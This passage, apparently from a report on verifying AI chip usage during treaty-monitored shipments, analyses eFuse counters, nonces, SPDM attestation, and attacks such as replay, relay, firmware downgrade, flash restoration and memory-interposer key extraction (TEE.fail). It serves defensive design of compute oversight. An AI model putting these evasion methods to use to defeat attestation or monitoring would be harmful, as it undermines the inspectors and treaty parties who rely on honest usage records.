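5. Start work.

If the host disconnects the programming voltage, the chip will not run. If the host cuts the power during the first four steps, it may lose one bit but gains no running time. The permanent start-up code should run the check at each start, because older firmware might skip it. Any later burns, such as one for each further 24 hours, need the same check. If the next bit fails, the chip must stop when the current block of time runs out.

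This order can also cause problems for honest owners. A fault in the programming circuit would disable the chip until someone repaired it. A faulty power supply that interrupted every start could use up the spare bits, and a chip with 100 spare bits would run out after 100 failed starts.

The programming supply should also be inside the chip's package. The chip could, for example, generate the programming voltage from its ordinary power supply. The host would then have to open the package to disconnect it, which is much harder across 1,000 chips than removing a small part from each board. The host would still control the ordinary supply and might lower it to weaken the burn, so the chip should measure the supply first and not start if the voltage is too low.

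The chip should count its burnt bits again at every start, in case a weak bit passed the first test and later reads as 0. Because the chip always burns the bit before it saves the record, an accidental power cut can leave the number in the record lower than the counter but never higher. If a chip has 40 burnt bits and a validly signed record with the number 41, either the hardware is faulty or someone has tampered with it.

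## Can an old attestation be presented as new, and what does a nonce prove?

In a replay attack, the host sends the verifier a response the chip produced earlier, without changing the chip's memory or firmware. Even a counter that never misses a burn does not help if the verifier receives an old reading.

In the convoy example, each chip arrives at site B with a correct record of 8,360 hours and 55 burnt bits. The host leaves both unchanged but gives the verifier a statement that the chip signed at site A. That statement lists 8,000 hours and 40 burnt bits, which match the verifier's notes exactly.

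This is the easiest of the three attacks. The host needs only a file for each chip, not access to the flash memory or old firmware. It doesn't need the statement it gave the inspectors, because it controls the computer around the chip and can request another one after they leave.

### The exchange with a nonce

A nonce prevents the host from presenting an old attestation as new, because every valid answer must depend on a number that did not exist when the old attestation was made. At site B, the exchange goes as follows.

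1. The verifier generates a random 256-bit number, notes the time and sends the number to the host's computer, which passes it to the chip.
2. The chip reads its usage record and its counter, adds the number and signs the whole statement.
3. The host's computer returns the signed statement.
4. The verifier checks the signature, checks that the statement contains the number it has just sent, and only then looks at the hours.

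The saved statement from site A contains a different number or none. The host cannot insert the new number, because changing the statement invalidates the signature.

The host could try to guess the nonce and have the chip sign the guess before the run. The nonce has 2^256 possible values, about 1.2 × 10^77. If a chip could sign a million guesses a second for the whole 20 days, the host would have about 1.7 × 10^12 signed guesses, and the chance that one of them matched the nonce would be about 1 in 10^65.

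The verifier's nonces have to be hard to guess. If it used the date or counted up from 1, the host could work out the nonce for day 20 and have the chip sign it on day 1. The host could also get early signatures if the verifier sent its list of nonces ahead to save time at site B, so each nonce has to stay secret until the chips have arrived there.

Some uses of a nonce don't require this secrecy. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) describes a chip that generates a nonce itself and works only after an authoriser has signed a licence for it. He calculates that a random 128-bit nonce would match one of 36 trillion earlier licences with a probability of about 10^-25. The chip could instead combine a serial number with a counter. Such nonces are predictable, but that does little harm because the authoriser holds the signing key and issues each licence deliberately. With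 a usage record, the signing key is inside a chip that the host possesses, so the host can get a signature on any nonce it can predict.

### Nonces, timestamps and epoch identifiers

Nonces are the usual way to show that an attestation is new, according to *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Certificate Management Protocols* (Tschofenig, Brockhaus and colleagues, 2026). The IETF, an internet standards body, compares nonces with two other methods in its general design for attestation, *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*. The last column of the table applies the comparison to a chip in transit.

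| Method | What the chip adds before signing | What the verifier has to trust | Chip that was switched off and has no trusted clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | The time | The chip's clock | Does not work |
| Nonce | A random number from the verifier | Its own random numbers | Works |
| Epoch identifier | The latest identifier that a distributor has sent to everyone | The distributor and the delivery of its messages | Works if the chip receives a current identifier on arrival, but less precisely |

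A timestamp requires one less message than a nonce, because the chip can sign without waiting for a challenge. But a chip without a battery loses the time when its power is off, so after starting it would have to get the time from the host's computer. The host could set that clock forward to the day of arrival, have the chip sign its record of 8,000 hours, and then begin the run. The IETF notes that many protected environments have the same weakness, since their only clock is outside them.

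Epoch identifiers suit large online services because the verifier does not have to remember a separate number for each device. A distributor sends out a new identifier at intervals, and every device includes the latest one in its statements. Because messages take time to arrive, the verifier usually accepts a few recent identifiers, which lets the host present an old statement as new. If the distributor issues a new identifier each week and the verifier accepts the current one and the one before, a statement could be almost two weeks old. The host could then have the chips sign first and hide nearly all of the 15-day run between signing and delivery.

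The IETF also warns that an attacker who delays identifiers can trick a verifier into accepting a statement from a past epoch. At site B, the verifier could avoid both problems by issuing one new identifier to all the chips on the spot, but that identifier would amount to a shared nonce. Sharing a nonce saves very little, since 1,000 separate nonces take up only 32 kilobytes.

With a nonce, the verifier can use its own clock, rather than the chip's, to check when the chip signed. If the verifier sends the nonce at time *t₁* and receives the answer at *t₂*, the chip must have signed between the two. The verifier can reject the answer if *t₂ − t₁* is too long.

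### The nonce field in SPDM

Hardware makers can use an existing standard for this exchange. The *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025) from DMTF, an industry association for computer management standards, defines messages that let one component check another's identity and firmware. The specification has also been an international standard since February 2026, as part of ISO/IEC's *Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026). The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) reports that new AI accelerators support SPDM.

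The GET_MEASUREMENTS request is used to get facts about a device's state, such as digests of its firmware. A request for signed measurements must include a 32-byte nonce. The device signs a log of the exchange, so the signature covers both the nonce and the measurements. A request for unsigned measurements contains no nonce, and anyone between the requester and the device could alter or replace the answer.

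The device adds its own 32-byte random nonce. For SPDM's related identity check, DMTF explains that the requester's nonce protects against replay, while the device's nonce stops the requester from dictating exactly what the device signs. Without the device's nonce, someone could get the device to sign a carefully chosen message and use the signature elsewhere.

DMTF says only that the requester "should" choose a random value, so the quality of the nonce depends on whoever writes the verifier's software. The specification's list of measurement types has no entry for hours of use, but it allows a free-form block whose format depends on the device, so a manufacturer could probably report a usage record there.

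### Apple's update approvals

An iPhone installs system software only with a signed approval from Apple's server. This prevents downgrades, much as a minimum version number would, because Apple can stop approving an old version (Apple, 2012). Apple had to add a nonce after people replayed these signed approvals on a large scale.

At first, the approval depended only on the phone's unique ID and the firmware version, as The Next Web (2011) reported. An approval therefore still worked after Apple had stopped issuing new ones for that version. Many owners wanted old versions because flaws in them let owners remove Apple's restrictions. The developer saurik, who ran the unofficial app store Cydia, saved approvals on his own server while Apple was still issuing them. According to The iPhone Wiki, this let owners return to any version for which the server held an approval.

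With iOS 5 in 2011, Apple had the phone generate a new random number at each restart. The phone sends this number to Apple with its ID and digests of the software, and Apple's signature covers the number. A saved approval contains an old number, so the phone rejects it. *Secure software updates*, in Apple's current security guide, still describes this process.

The Next Web reported that after the nonce was introduced, owners could still use saved approvals for versions before iOS 5, which did not require it. Slides by iH8sn0w (2012), a developer of such tools, show that on one iPad model the start-up code from those earlier versions could also be used to get around the nonce check in later ones. Owners could still avoid the check on some older devices because their permanent start-up code had a flaw that Apple could not fix with an update.

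Later devices require two matching nonces, one of them for the Secure Enclave, but the iPhone Wiki lists a method called prometheus for using saved approvals on these devices. The wiki also says that a saved approval works only if the nonces match, so the method must depend on getting the phone to produce a nonce for which the owner already has an approval.

In Apple's system, the phone both generates and checks the nonce, and the phone belongs to the person who wants to replay the approval. That person can look for old code that skips the check or for a way to make the phone repeat a nonce. The verifier of an AI chip is in a better position because it generates and checks the nonce itself. If old firmware on the chip ignored the nonce, the chip's answer would fail the verifier's check. The verifier must still protect its random number generator, because a host who could influence it could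 prepare answers in advance.

### A new signature on an old record

A valid answer with the right nonce proves that someone with the chip's key signed it after the verifier generated the nonce, but not that the answer is true.

If the host restored an earlier copy of the chip's memory or ran older firmware on the way to site B, the chip there reads 8,000 hours from memory, adds the verifier's nonce and signs the result. The signature passes every check because the nonce doesn't affect what is in the memory.

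The IETF states this limit directly: the verifier cannot use a nonce alone to decide whether a value is recent, because the value may be much older than the nonce. It suggests that the device could also report how much time passed between producing the value and signing it. The verifier would add this to the time since it sent the nonce and check whether the total was acceptable:

(*t₂ − t₁*) + (*t*_signed − *t*_produced) < limit

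This works for a device with a reliable internal timer, such as a sensor that took a reading an hour ago, but it does not detect a restored usage record. If "produced" means when the chip read its memory, the elapsed time is a few milliseconds, whatever the host did to that memory beforehand. If it means when the chip last updated the record, the chip would have to measure how long it had been switched off.

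Some devices also measure their state only at start-up and repeat those values when asked. In SPDM, a device can indicate that it does not produce fresh measurements on request, and the requester must then reset it to get new ones. If an AI chip measured its hours of use this way, the host could start it at 8,000 hours and run it for 15 days, then leave it on until the inspection. The chip would then sign a report of 8,000 hours. Restarting it before requesting the report would make it read its hours again and reveal the extra use.

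The verifier needs both the nonce and the monotonic counter. After a hidden run and a restoration, the chip has 55 burnt bits. If the verifier asks for the number of burnt bits without a nonce, the host can present an old statement from when the number was 40. With a nonce but no counter, the chip cannot show that its restored record is out of date.

### When a different chip answers

The nonce also doesn't show which chip signed the response. In a relay attack, the host passes the verifier's nonce to another genuine chip and returns that chip's response. Suppose the host keeps some unused chips in a warehouse. When the verifier sends a nonce to a used chip at another site, the host forwards it over a network to one of the unused chips, which signs a true statement about itself.

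The verifier can prevent this substitution by recording the identity of each chip at site A, including the public key that matches the chip's signing key. The answer from the warehouse would then fail, because it would be signed with a key that the verifier had not recorded. Cloud companies use a similar check. The Trusted Computing Group says that verifying a serial number can reassure customers that their work is running on the particular machine they were promised.

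A list of chip identities does not show where the chips are. Suppose the host delivers 1,000 dummy boards to site B and keeps the real accelerators switched off in its undeclared building until the inspection. It then switches them on and relays each nonce from site B to the matching chip. Every answer is signed with a listed key and correctly reports 8,000 hours, and the host can begin the run once the inspectors are satisfied.

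*Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) describes this problem in cloud computing, where an attestation certifies what code is running but not where it is running. The paper compares two proposed remedies.

Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA) ties the attestation to a security component in the data centre's own computer and limits how long an answer may take. The time limit exposes relays over long distances, but shorter ones would be harder to catch. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so relaying to a building 50 kilometres away would add only about half a millisecond to the round trip. If the time a chip takes to sign varies by more than that, the delay would probably go unnoticed.

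In the other, Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement, the data centre operator signs a token certifying that a particular machine belongs to its inventory. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach point out that a dishonest operator could move the machine elsewhere and it would still pass until the token expired or the operator updated the inventory. This is a serious weakness for the convoy, because the operator may be the host. The inspectors would do better to connect their own equipment directly to each chip, with no network in between.

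### When the host has the key

The downgrade attack on AMD's Naples processors showed that someone with an extracted attestation key can forge attestations. A nonce doesn't prevent this, because the host can sign the nonce with the extracted key. The 15 bits burnt during the run are still in the chip, but the verifier learns about them only through signed statements, which the host can forge. The list of identities doesn't help either, because the extracted key is on it.

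Three attacks published in 2025, WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, gave further reason to doubt that server processors can keep their keys secret from a host. All three target the encrypted memory that protects cloud customers' programs, using an interposer, a device that sits on the connection between a processor and its memory. According to Intel's announcement on *TEE.fail* (2025), WireTap and Battering RAM affected an older generation of its server processors with DDR4 memory, and TEE.fail extended WireTap to newer ones with DDR5.

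Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, built their interposer from second-hand parts for less than 1,000 dollars. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about 170,000 dollars. The processors encrypt the same data in memory to the same result each time, so someone who watches long enough can recognise patterns and work out secrets. The researchers obtained a key from a fully updated Intel machine that let them sign forged attestations. On AMD's newest server processors, they extracted signing keys from a program running in protected memory.

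This affected GPUs even though the researchers attacked the processor beside them. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains that NVIDIA's protected mode for GPUs works only in combination with a similar feature in the main processor. A verifier therefore checks two signed reports, one from the GPU and one from the processor. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the same arrangement for a newer generation of GPUs.

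Chuang and colleagues forged the processor's report and combined it with a genuine GPU report from a different computer. This let them pass NVIDIA's attestation while running AI workloads without protection. They did not need to extract a key from a GPU, because they had in effect relayed that GPU's report. A verifier with a list of the expected GPUs could have detected the substitution.

An AI chip that signs its usage record with its own key would not be exposed to this attack. The danger is greater if the main processor keeps the record, or if the verifier relies on the processor's signature to establish which GPU is attached. Newer services, such as Intel's (2026), check the processor and GPU together, and a draft IETF format is intended to confirm that the two are cryptographically bound. But if the processor's signature is the only evidence of the connection, someone with a stolen processor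 key could still forge it.

### What the vendors did

Intel said that TEE.fail did not change its position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD gave the same reason for not planning any mitigation. Chuang and colleagues expect the attack to remain possible for the foreseeable future because, they report, Intel indicated that it could not fix the memory encryption in existing processors with an update.

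This position makes some sense for a cloud company's locked data centre, where customers already trust the operator to keep attackers away from the machines. Some designs for attesting AI models make the same assumption. *PAL\*M* (2026), for example, excludes memory interposers and physically swapped GPUs from its threat model. A host with 1,000 chips and 20 days could attempt either, so a verifier cannot apply a security claim based on that assumption to a shipment.

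Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting only specific processors that the user knows are in secure places. This only partly solves the problem for chips in transit, because an accepted chip leaves its secure place when the convoy departs, and the host could extract its key on the way.

Fitting an interposer to every machine in a large shipment would be slow, but software can sometimes extract keys too. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack on AMD's Milan server processors that obtained the root secret behind their attestation keys. AMD derives these keys from the secret and the firmware version, much as Buhren and colleagues had proposed for the older Naples series. Someone who has the root secret can therefore also calculate the key for a patched firmware version.

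Manufacturers can respond to a known theft by revoking the stolen key's certificate. The verifier then has to check whether each certificate is still good, and the host could replay an old "good" reply unless the check uses a nonce. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* describes such a check for the certificates behind its lists of expected GPU firmware, with a field that shows whether the nonce in the reply matches the one in the request. However, revocation depends on somebody discovering the theft, and a host who had extracted keys to hide a run would have good reason to keep it secret.

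Petrie's off-switch design keeps no secret in the chip, so an attacker has none to extract. The chip only checks the authoriser's signatures, which takes a public key. A usage record cannot work that way, because the chip has to sign its own answer and needs a secret key to do so. A designer can at least give every chip a different key, so that extracting one does not compromise the rest.

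## What must be checked at departure and at arrival?

A nonce, a minimum firmware version and a monotonic counter each stop one way of falsifying the usage record, so an inspection has to combine them. For the convoy, inspectors would take a signed reading from each chip at site A and another at site B, then compare the two. They cannot count on readings in between. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) points out that chips cannot answer cryptographic challenges during shipping or warehousing, so a location check that relies on those answers would miss a diversion in transit.

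Suppose each of the 1,000 accelerators has a strict counter. The chip's permanent start-up code burns an eFuse at every power-up, and the chip burns another before each additional 24 hours of running.

### The reading at site A

For each chip, the departure check goes as follows.

1. The inspectors connect their own equipment directly to the chip and switch it on. The start-up code burns a bit, which brings the counter, C, to 40.
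2. They send a random nonce, N₁.
3. The chip signs a statement containing its identity, its firmware version v, its minimum version m, the counter C, a hash of its usage record, and N₁. It sends the record itself separately.
4. The inspectors check the signature and the nonce, and recompute the hash from the record. If m is below 4, they ask the owner to raise it and then take a new reading.
5. They enter the results and the chip's public key in a ledger that the host cannot alter.
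6. They switch the chip off and watch the host's staff pack it.

The check of m has to happen here. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, a plan for monitoring AI training through records on the chips, Shavit (2023) warns that an owner might delay a firmware update until shortly before an inspection. He suggests that chips may have to prove earlier that they have the update.

The reading at site A also needs a nonce, N₁, to show that the chip is there, even though an old statement would show a lower counter and so make any later use look larger. Without N₁, the host could pack a dummy board and present a statement that the real chip signed that morning, while the real chip kept running somewhere else. If the counter recorded only power-ups, it would still read 40 when the host later switched the chip off and put it in the crate.

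### The reading at site B

At site B the inspectors confirm that the chip has no power, connect their equipment and switch the chip on. They generate a new nonce, N₂, and ask for the same statement. Switching the chip on burns a bit, so the counter will be higher than it was at site A even if the chip never left its crate.

| Field | Site A | Site B, chip unused | Site B, after a 15-day run and a restored flash memory |
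|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Chip's own key | Same key | Same key |
| Firmware version v | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Minimum version m | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Counter C | 40 | 41 | 56 |
| Hours in the record | 8,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Nonce | N₁ | N₂ | N₂ |

(The figure of 55 burnt bits in the earlier examples left out the start that the check itself causes.)

The inspectors accept a chip only if it meets all of these conditions:

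- The signature matches the public key in the ledger for that chip.
- The statement contains N₂ and arrives within the time limit.
- The firmware version and the minimum version are the same as at site A.
- C₂ = C₁ + k + t, where k is the number of times the inspectors started the chip at site B and t is the number of starts that both sides agreed to allow on the way.
- The record is the one from site A with entries added for those k + t starts, and nothing else.

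Normally k is 1 and t is 0. If a server restarts once while the inspectors are setting it up, k is 2 and the counter should read 42.

Each start allowed in transit weakens the check, because one burnt bit permits up to 24 hours of running, and the host could remove those hours from the record by restoring the flash memory. If the parties allow one test per chip, they also allow the host up to a day's use of all 1,000 chips.

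The chip must also be off when the inspectors reach it. Suppose the convoy gets to site B on day 5, and the host installs the chips and runs them until the inspectors come on day 20. If the chip counted only power-ups, its counter would read 41, the same as for an unused chip. Burning another bit every 24 hours would reveal the run, but inspectors who find a chip already running should treat that as a failed check whatever the counter reads.

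### Each attack against the rule

To prepare a replay, the host could start each chip once after the inspectors leave site A and have it sign a statement with a nonce of the host's choosing. That statement would show 8,000 hours and a counter of 41, the values the inspectors expect at site B. They could detect the replay only by checking the nonce.

Checking the chip's identity rules out a response from an unused chip in a warehouse. It also stops the host from running 500 of the chips and using the other 500 to respond in their place.

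The chip refuses a downgrade to firmware version 3 because m is already 4. If the inspectors had let the chip leave with m at 3, the host could have run version 3 for 15 days without adding any hours to the record. The permanent start-up code would still have burned a bit when the run began, so the counter would read at least 42 at site B. From this, the inspectors could tell that there had been an extra start, but not how long the chip then ran.

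| Attack | What the inspectors see at site B | What catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Statement signed soon after departure | 8,000 hours, C = 41, wrong nonce | Nonce |
| Answer from an unused chip in a warehouse | Correct nonce, unknown key | Identity |
| Answer relayed from the right chip in another building | Every field correct | No field, so the inspectors must connect directly to the chip |
| Older firmware, with m = 4 at site A | Nothing, because version 3 never starts | Minimum version |
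| Older firmware, with m = 3 at site A | 8,000 hours, C = 42 or more | The reading of m at site A, and the counter |
| Flash restored, counter in eFuses | 8,000 hours, C = 56 | Counter |
| Flash restored, counter in the same flash | 8,000 hours, C = 41 | Nothing |

### Why two nonces and a ledger are not enough

If the counter is stored in the same flash memory as the record, the host passes even a check that uses two fresh nonces, a valid signature and an accurate ledger. A short proof shows that no better acceptance rule would help.

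Let *s* be everything in the chip that the host can copy and write back. Let *d* be everything else, including the signing key K. When the chip receives a nonce N, its answer depends only on these:

A(N) = Sign_K(report(*d*, *s*), N)

Suppose that running the chip changes *s* but not *d*.

1. The chip leaves the check at site A in the state (*d*, *s*₁), and the ledger holds the values it reported.
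2. An honest host leaves the chip in its crate, so it reaches site B in the state (*d*, *s*₁).
3. A dishonest host copies *s*₁ and runs the chip for 15 days, which changes the state to (*d*, *s*₂). The host then writes *s*₁ back, and the chip reaches site B in the state (*d*, *s*₁).
4. The two chips are now in the same state, so they give the same answer to any N₂. A rule that accepts the unused chip must also accept the used one.

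(If the chip adds random numbers of its own, as some standards require, those numbers will differ. But they are no more likely to come from the used chip than from the unused one.)

A third nonce at site B would not help, because the two chips would give identical responses to that one too. A more detailed ledger would not help either, because even if the inspectors kept a complete copy of the flash memory at site A, it would match the restored memory. Storing N₁ on the chip would rule out copies made before the departure check, but the host can make its copy just after the check, when the memory already contains N₁.

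Chu and colleagues made a similar argument about cloud programs, which cannot tell a restored disk from an ordinary crash when they restart. Unlike such a program, the verifier has a ledger, but its entries stop at site A, before the host does anything wrong.

The proof fails if running the chip changes *d*. When the counter is in eFuses, the 15-day run burns 15 bits that the host cannot restore, so the two chips are no longer in the same state and their signed answers can differ. Without memory that the host cannot restore, the verifier has to rely on independent evidence such as seals and cameras.

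### Can other computers remember for the chip?

Cloud researchers have found ways for outsiders to keep a record of the past that a single machine lacks. Brandenburger and colleagues had each client of an online service keep a small, fixed amount of data about the service's past operations. If a dishonest server restores an old state and shows two clients different histories, it has to keep those histories separate permanently, because the clients would notice the inconsistency if it ever merged them.

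This method resembles the verifier's ledger, but it relies on an honest client that takes part in every operation and remembers it. In the undeclared building, only the host uses the chips, so there is no honest client to remember the run.

Another approach is to have other machines store the counter, as Matetic and colleagues did in ROTE. Their group needs

n = f + 2u + 1

machines to withstand f compromised machines and u that cannot be reached at a given moment. An update reaches at least n − u machines, and so does a later request for the latest value. These two sets must have at least n − 2u = f + 1 machines in common, so at least one of the machines in both is honest and has the latest value. With f = 1 and u = 2, for example, the group needs six machines.

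Nimble, a system from 2023, also relies on other machines to protect cloud programs. Chu and colleagues explain that copying every disk write immediately would be too slow, so a program has to signal to Nimble when copying is necessary.

These systems suit cloud servers, which are always connected and have many other machines nearby that the attacker does not control, but a chip in a lorry has neither advantage. The 1,000 chips could not reliably store the counter for one another, because the host could reset them all at once. The treaty's inspectorate could run the machines that store the counter, but the host could then disconnect the chips from the network. If the chips kept working while disconnected, the inspectorate's machines would still have 40 as the latest value at the end of the hidden run.

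Shavit considers two ways to handle training records. A chip could send each signed entry to a server that the verifier trusts and wait for an acknowledgement before continuing, or it could store the entry in on-chip memory that only the firmware can write to. With the first method, the chip would have to stop working whenever it could not reach the server. Shavit recommends on-chip storage for data centres with no outside connection, and the same reasoning applies to chips in transit.

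Petrie's proposed remedy for licences, which is to require new permission from the regulator at every start, is a version of the first arrangement. Each request contains random data, so the host could not reuse an earlier permission by restoring old memory. The regulator would sign no permissions during the 20-day journey, which would prevent the hidden run instead of recording it.

Requiring the regulator's permission at every start would not remove the need for protected memory altogether. If an older firmware version runs without permission, the chip needs a minimum version number to block it, stored where the host cannot restore an earlier value. The owner would also depend on the regulator at every start for the rest of the chip's life. Requiring permission only for shipments would be less of a burden, but the chip would then have to keep a record of whether it is in transit.

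### Counting only during shipments

The same difficulty arises if the chip counts power-ups only while it is travelling. Counting only those power-ups would save the eFuses that everyday restarts would use up. The design below is an illustration, not an established proposal, although it uses the spare eFuses that Petrie suggested for recording licences.

The inspectors at site A switch the chip into a transit mode that burns a bit at every power-up. The inspectors at site B take their reading and switch the mode off, so the owner can restart the chip as often as necessary between shipments without burning bits.

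If the chip stored the mode in flash memory, the host could defeat the scheme with two restorations. At site A, it would copy the flash before the inspectors switched counting on and again after they left. In transit, it would restore the earlier copy, run the chip for 15 days without burning a bit, and then restore the later copy. The counter would then show the value the inspectors expected at site B.

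The mode therefore needs its own row of eFuses, because a single bit cannot switch counting on and off repeatedly. Counting is on when the number of burnt mode bits is odd and off when it is even. A new chip has no burnt mode bits, so counting starts off. The inspectors burn one bit at site A, which turns counting on, and another at site B, which turns it off.

The host might also find a way to burn mode bits. It could burn one to stop the counting, run the chip, and burn another to restart the counting. The inspectors at site B would then find three burned mode bits instead of one. They have to check how many bits are burned, not just whether counting is on, because counting would be on in both cases.

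Each shipment uses three bits, two for the mode and one for the start at site B. A chip with 100 spare bits could be shipped 33 times, probably more than it would ever need.

Because an unused chip burns so few bits, the designer could also make the chip count much more finely in transit. If the chip burned a bit before every hour of running and refused to run once it had none left, 100 bits would stop the hidden run after about four days. A host that ran the chip until it stopped would leave its counter full, and the inspectors would see that immediately.

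Shipment-only counting has two drawbacks. The permanent start-up code has to read the mode bits and do the counting, so the scheme would suit new designs better than chips already in use. It also records nothing if the owner moves chips without telling the inspectors, because nobody will have switched counting on.

### How many chips to check

If inspectors cannot check all 1,000 chips at site B, they can check a random sample. Suppose the host ran 1 per cent of the chips. If *q* is the share of chips that the host ran and *s* is the number the inspectors check, the chance of finding at least one is approximately

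1 − (1 − *q*)^*s*

With *q* = 0.01 and *s* = 300, the formula gives about 95 per cent. It treats each choice as independent, which is accurate when the sample is a small part of a large stock. Here the inspectors check 300 of the 1,000 chips and never check the same chip twice, so the exact figure is higher, about 97 per cent.

Shavit calculated sample sizes for a wider problem, finding evidence of a large training run among all the chips an owner has. In his scheme, chips save traces of the model they are training at random times, on average once every ten days in his worked figures. A chip could therefore take part in a run without saving anything. In a run of 15 days, about 22 per cent of the chips would have no trace, so his formula calls for a larger sample to make up for them. A counter that burns a bit at every start leaves evidence on every chip used. If one inspection covers the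 whole period, his formula then becomes

*s* ≥ log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − *q*)

where *p* is the probability of detection that the inspectors want. For *p* = 0.95 and *q* = 0.01, the answer is 299 chips.

The right sample size depends on how small a violation the inspectors need to find. This table gives the exact numbers for a shipment of 1,000, assuming that every used chip fails the check.

| Chips the host ran | Chips to check for a 95% chance of finding one | For a 99% chance |
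|---|---|---|
| 1 | 950 | 990 |
| 10 | 258 | 368 |
| 100 | 29 | 43 |
| 780 | 2 | 4 |

The last row is the number of H100s the host would need to reach the draft treaty's prohibited level of 10^24 FLOP in 15 days, on the same assumptions as before. Two checks would probably expose a run that large. Ten chips running for 15 days would perform only a little over 1 per cent of 10^24 FLOP, so a verifier worried only about prohibited training runs might accept a small sample. A verifier who wants to show that no chip ran has to check almost every chip.

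The host must not know in advance which chips the inspectors will choose. If the inspectors named their 300 chips at site A, the host would leave those idle and run the other 700. The inspectors should therefore take readings from all 1,000 chips at departure and draw the sample only after the crates reach site B.

Sampling may be more useful for physical examination than for signed readings. Once a chip is in a working server, a signed reading should take little time, and inspectors could probably automate it for the whole shipment. Looking for signs that someone has opened a package or altered a board is much slower. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) proposes that inspectors name a random sample of chips by their unique identifiers and check those for tampering. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) would also check the locations and owners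 of random samples from manufacture until the chips are destroyed.

A physical examination can also miss tampering. If the inspectors recognised an altered chip only half the time, they would have to examine about twice as many chips to have the same chance of finding one.

### Who has to be there

Someone the verifier trusts has to be present at both sites, because the signed statement cannot show who switched the chip on, whether it was off beforehand or what is at the other end of the cable. A video link would be cheaper, but Avellar and Grunewald warn that a host could replace the live feed with an AI-generated one. The host could also film a convincing board while another chip answered from elsewhere.

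Inspectors who visit in person may still be shown the wrong hardware. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment of three men connected with the server maker Super Micro, who allegedly conspired to smuggle AI chips to China. According to the charges, the scheme used non-working replica servers with manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers to replace equipment that had already left. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the local law firm during an inspection.

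The recommended checks are to verify the credentials of everyone who represents the company, look for signs of altered labels, and test that the equipment works. A further suggestion is to screen chips quickly by serial number and then have the chip sign an attestation as confirmation. A replica that did not work could not have signed N₂.

Different teams may inspect the chips at the two sites, especially if the convoy crosses a border. The team at site B needs the ledger from site A and should not get it from anyone travelling with the convoy. If the host could change the recorded counter from 40 to 55, a reading of 56 at site B would look correct. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would have the sending and receiving countries coordinate with the treaty's inspectorate on routing, custody and receipt. The inspectorate could therefore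 hold the ledger and send it directly to the team at site B.

A host that does not want inspectors inside its data centre could still agree to the check. Shavit suggests taking chips to a neutral site for inspection, after removing sensitive parts such as data storage. The convoy could stop at such a site just before site B, as long as the inspectors then seal the crates or stay with them until they arrive.

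### What a mismatch justifies

A failed check is a reason to investigate, but the next step depends on which field failed and on how many chips. Suppose one chip in the shipment has a counter of 42 instead of 41. A technician or a customs officer may have switched it on, or a power failure may have interrupted the start at site B. The inspectors could hold that chip, ask for an explanation and check the explanation against the transport records. The extra bit allows at most 24 hours of undeclared use on one chip, which is far too little for a large training run.

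If all 1,000 chips read 56 and their records still show 8,000 hours, an accident is no longer plausible, because someone must also have restored the memories. This is strong evidence of deliberate concealment, and it would give the inspectors grounds to keep the whole shipment, examine the boards and ask where the convoy had been. It does not show what the chips computed, so the inspectors would need other evidence to prove that the host had trained a prohibited model.

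If a reading returns a wrong nonce or an unknown key, the inspectors should first repeat it with a new nonce, because they may have mixed up two cables or ledger entries. Neither result by itself suggests that the chip ran. If the inspectors still cannot get a valid response from the right chip, they should treat it as missing.

A host might also destroy the chips it had used, so that they could not report their counters, and say that they broke in transit. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 GPUs in which about 0.45 per cent a year needed replacement. At that rate, a shipment of 1,000 chips would have about a one-in-four chance of losing a chip in 20 days. This is only a rough guide, because chips in crates face knocks instead of heavy use. Ten dead chips in such a shipment would still be suspicious, though one could be an ordinary failure.

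The inspectors should therefore count a chip that cannot respond as a failed check and keep what is left of it. The draft treaty would already forbid countries from destroying AI chips without oversight. Shavit argues that refusing to cooperate with the checks would be a sign of guilt, as it is in a financial audit.

If the inspectors check only a sample, a single confirmed mismatch is a good reason to check every remaining chip. One used chip among 300 sampled suggests there may be two or three more among the other 700. The departure readings for those chips are already in the ledger.

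The inspectors can then examine the suspect chips physically. Shavit expects this to work well because most attacks on hardware damage a chip in ways that are very hard to hide. The TEE.fail attack is a reason for some caution, because it used a device outside the processor to read secrets from the connection between the processor and its memory. Finding no damage would not invalidate a counter reading of 56.

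Avellar and Grunewald separate detection from punishment in their proposals for export controls. A discrepancy leads to an investigation, and enforcement follows only if the investigation confirms a violation. A treaty would need the same separation, and the parties should also agree before the first shipment how many extra bits, failed readings or dead chips trigger each response. Otherwise they will have to negotiate those limits after one side has been accused.

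## Which of these defences do today's AI chips have?

The convoy inspection depended on a chip that refuses old firmware, burns an eFuse at every start and signs a statement about both. NVIDIA documents protection against old firmware for several of its data-centre GPUs. It is much harder to establish whether any of these GPUs could protect a usage count.

In 2024 Petrie described public documentation on the security features of AI chips as "quite limited". Proposals for verifying chip use often take NVIDIA's H100 as their example, so NVIDIA's public documentation matters most. AMD's Instinct accelerators and Google's TPUs are different designs, and inspectors should not assume that they have the same security features as an H100.

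### How NVIDIA's GPUs refuse old firmware

According to NVIDIA, its GPUs have authenticated their firmware since the Volta V100. The Turing and Ampere generations added firmware revocation and countermeasures against fault injection. Hopper, the generation of the H100, added a root of trust on the GPU's silicon.

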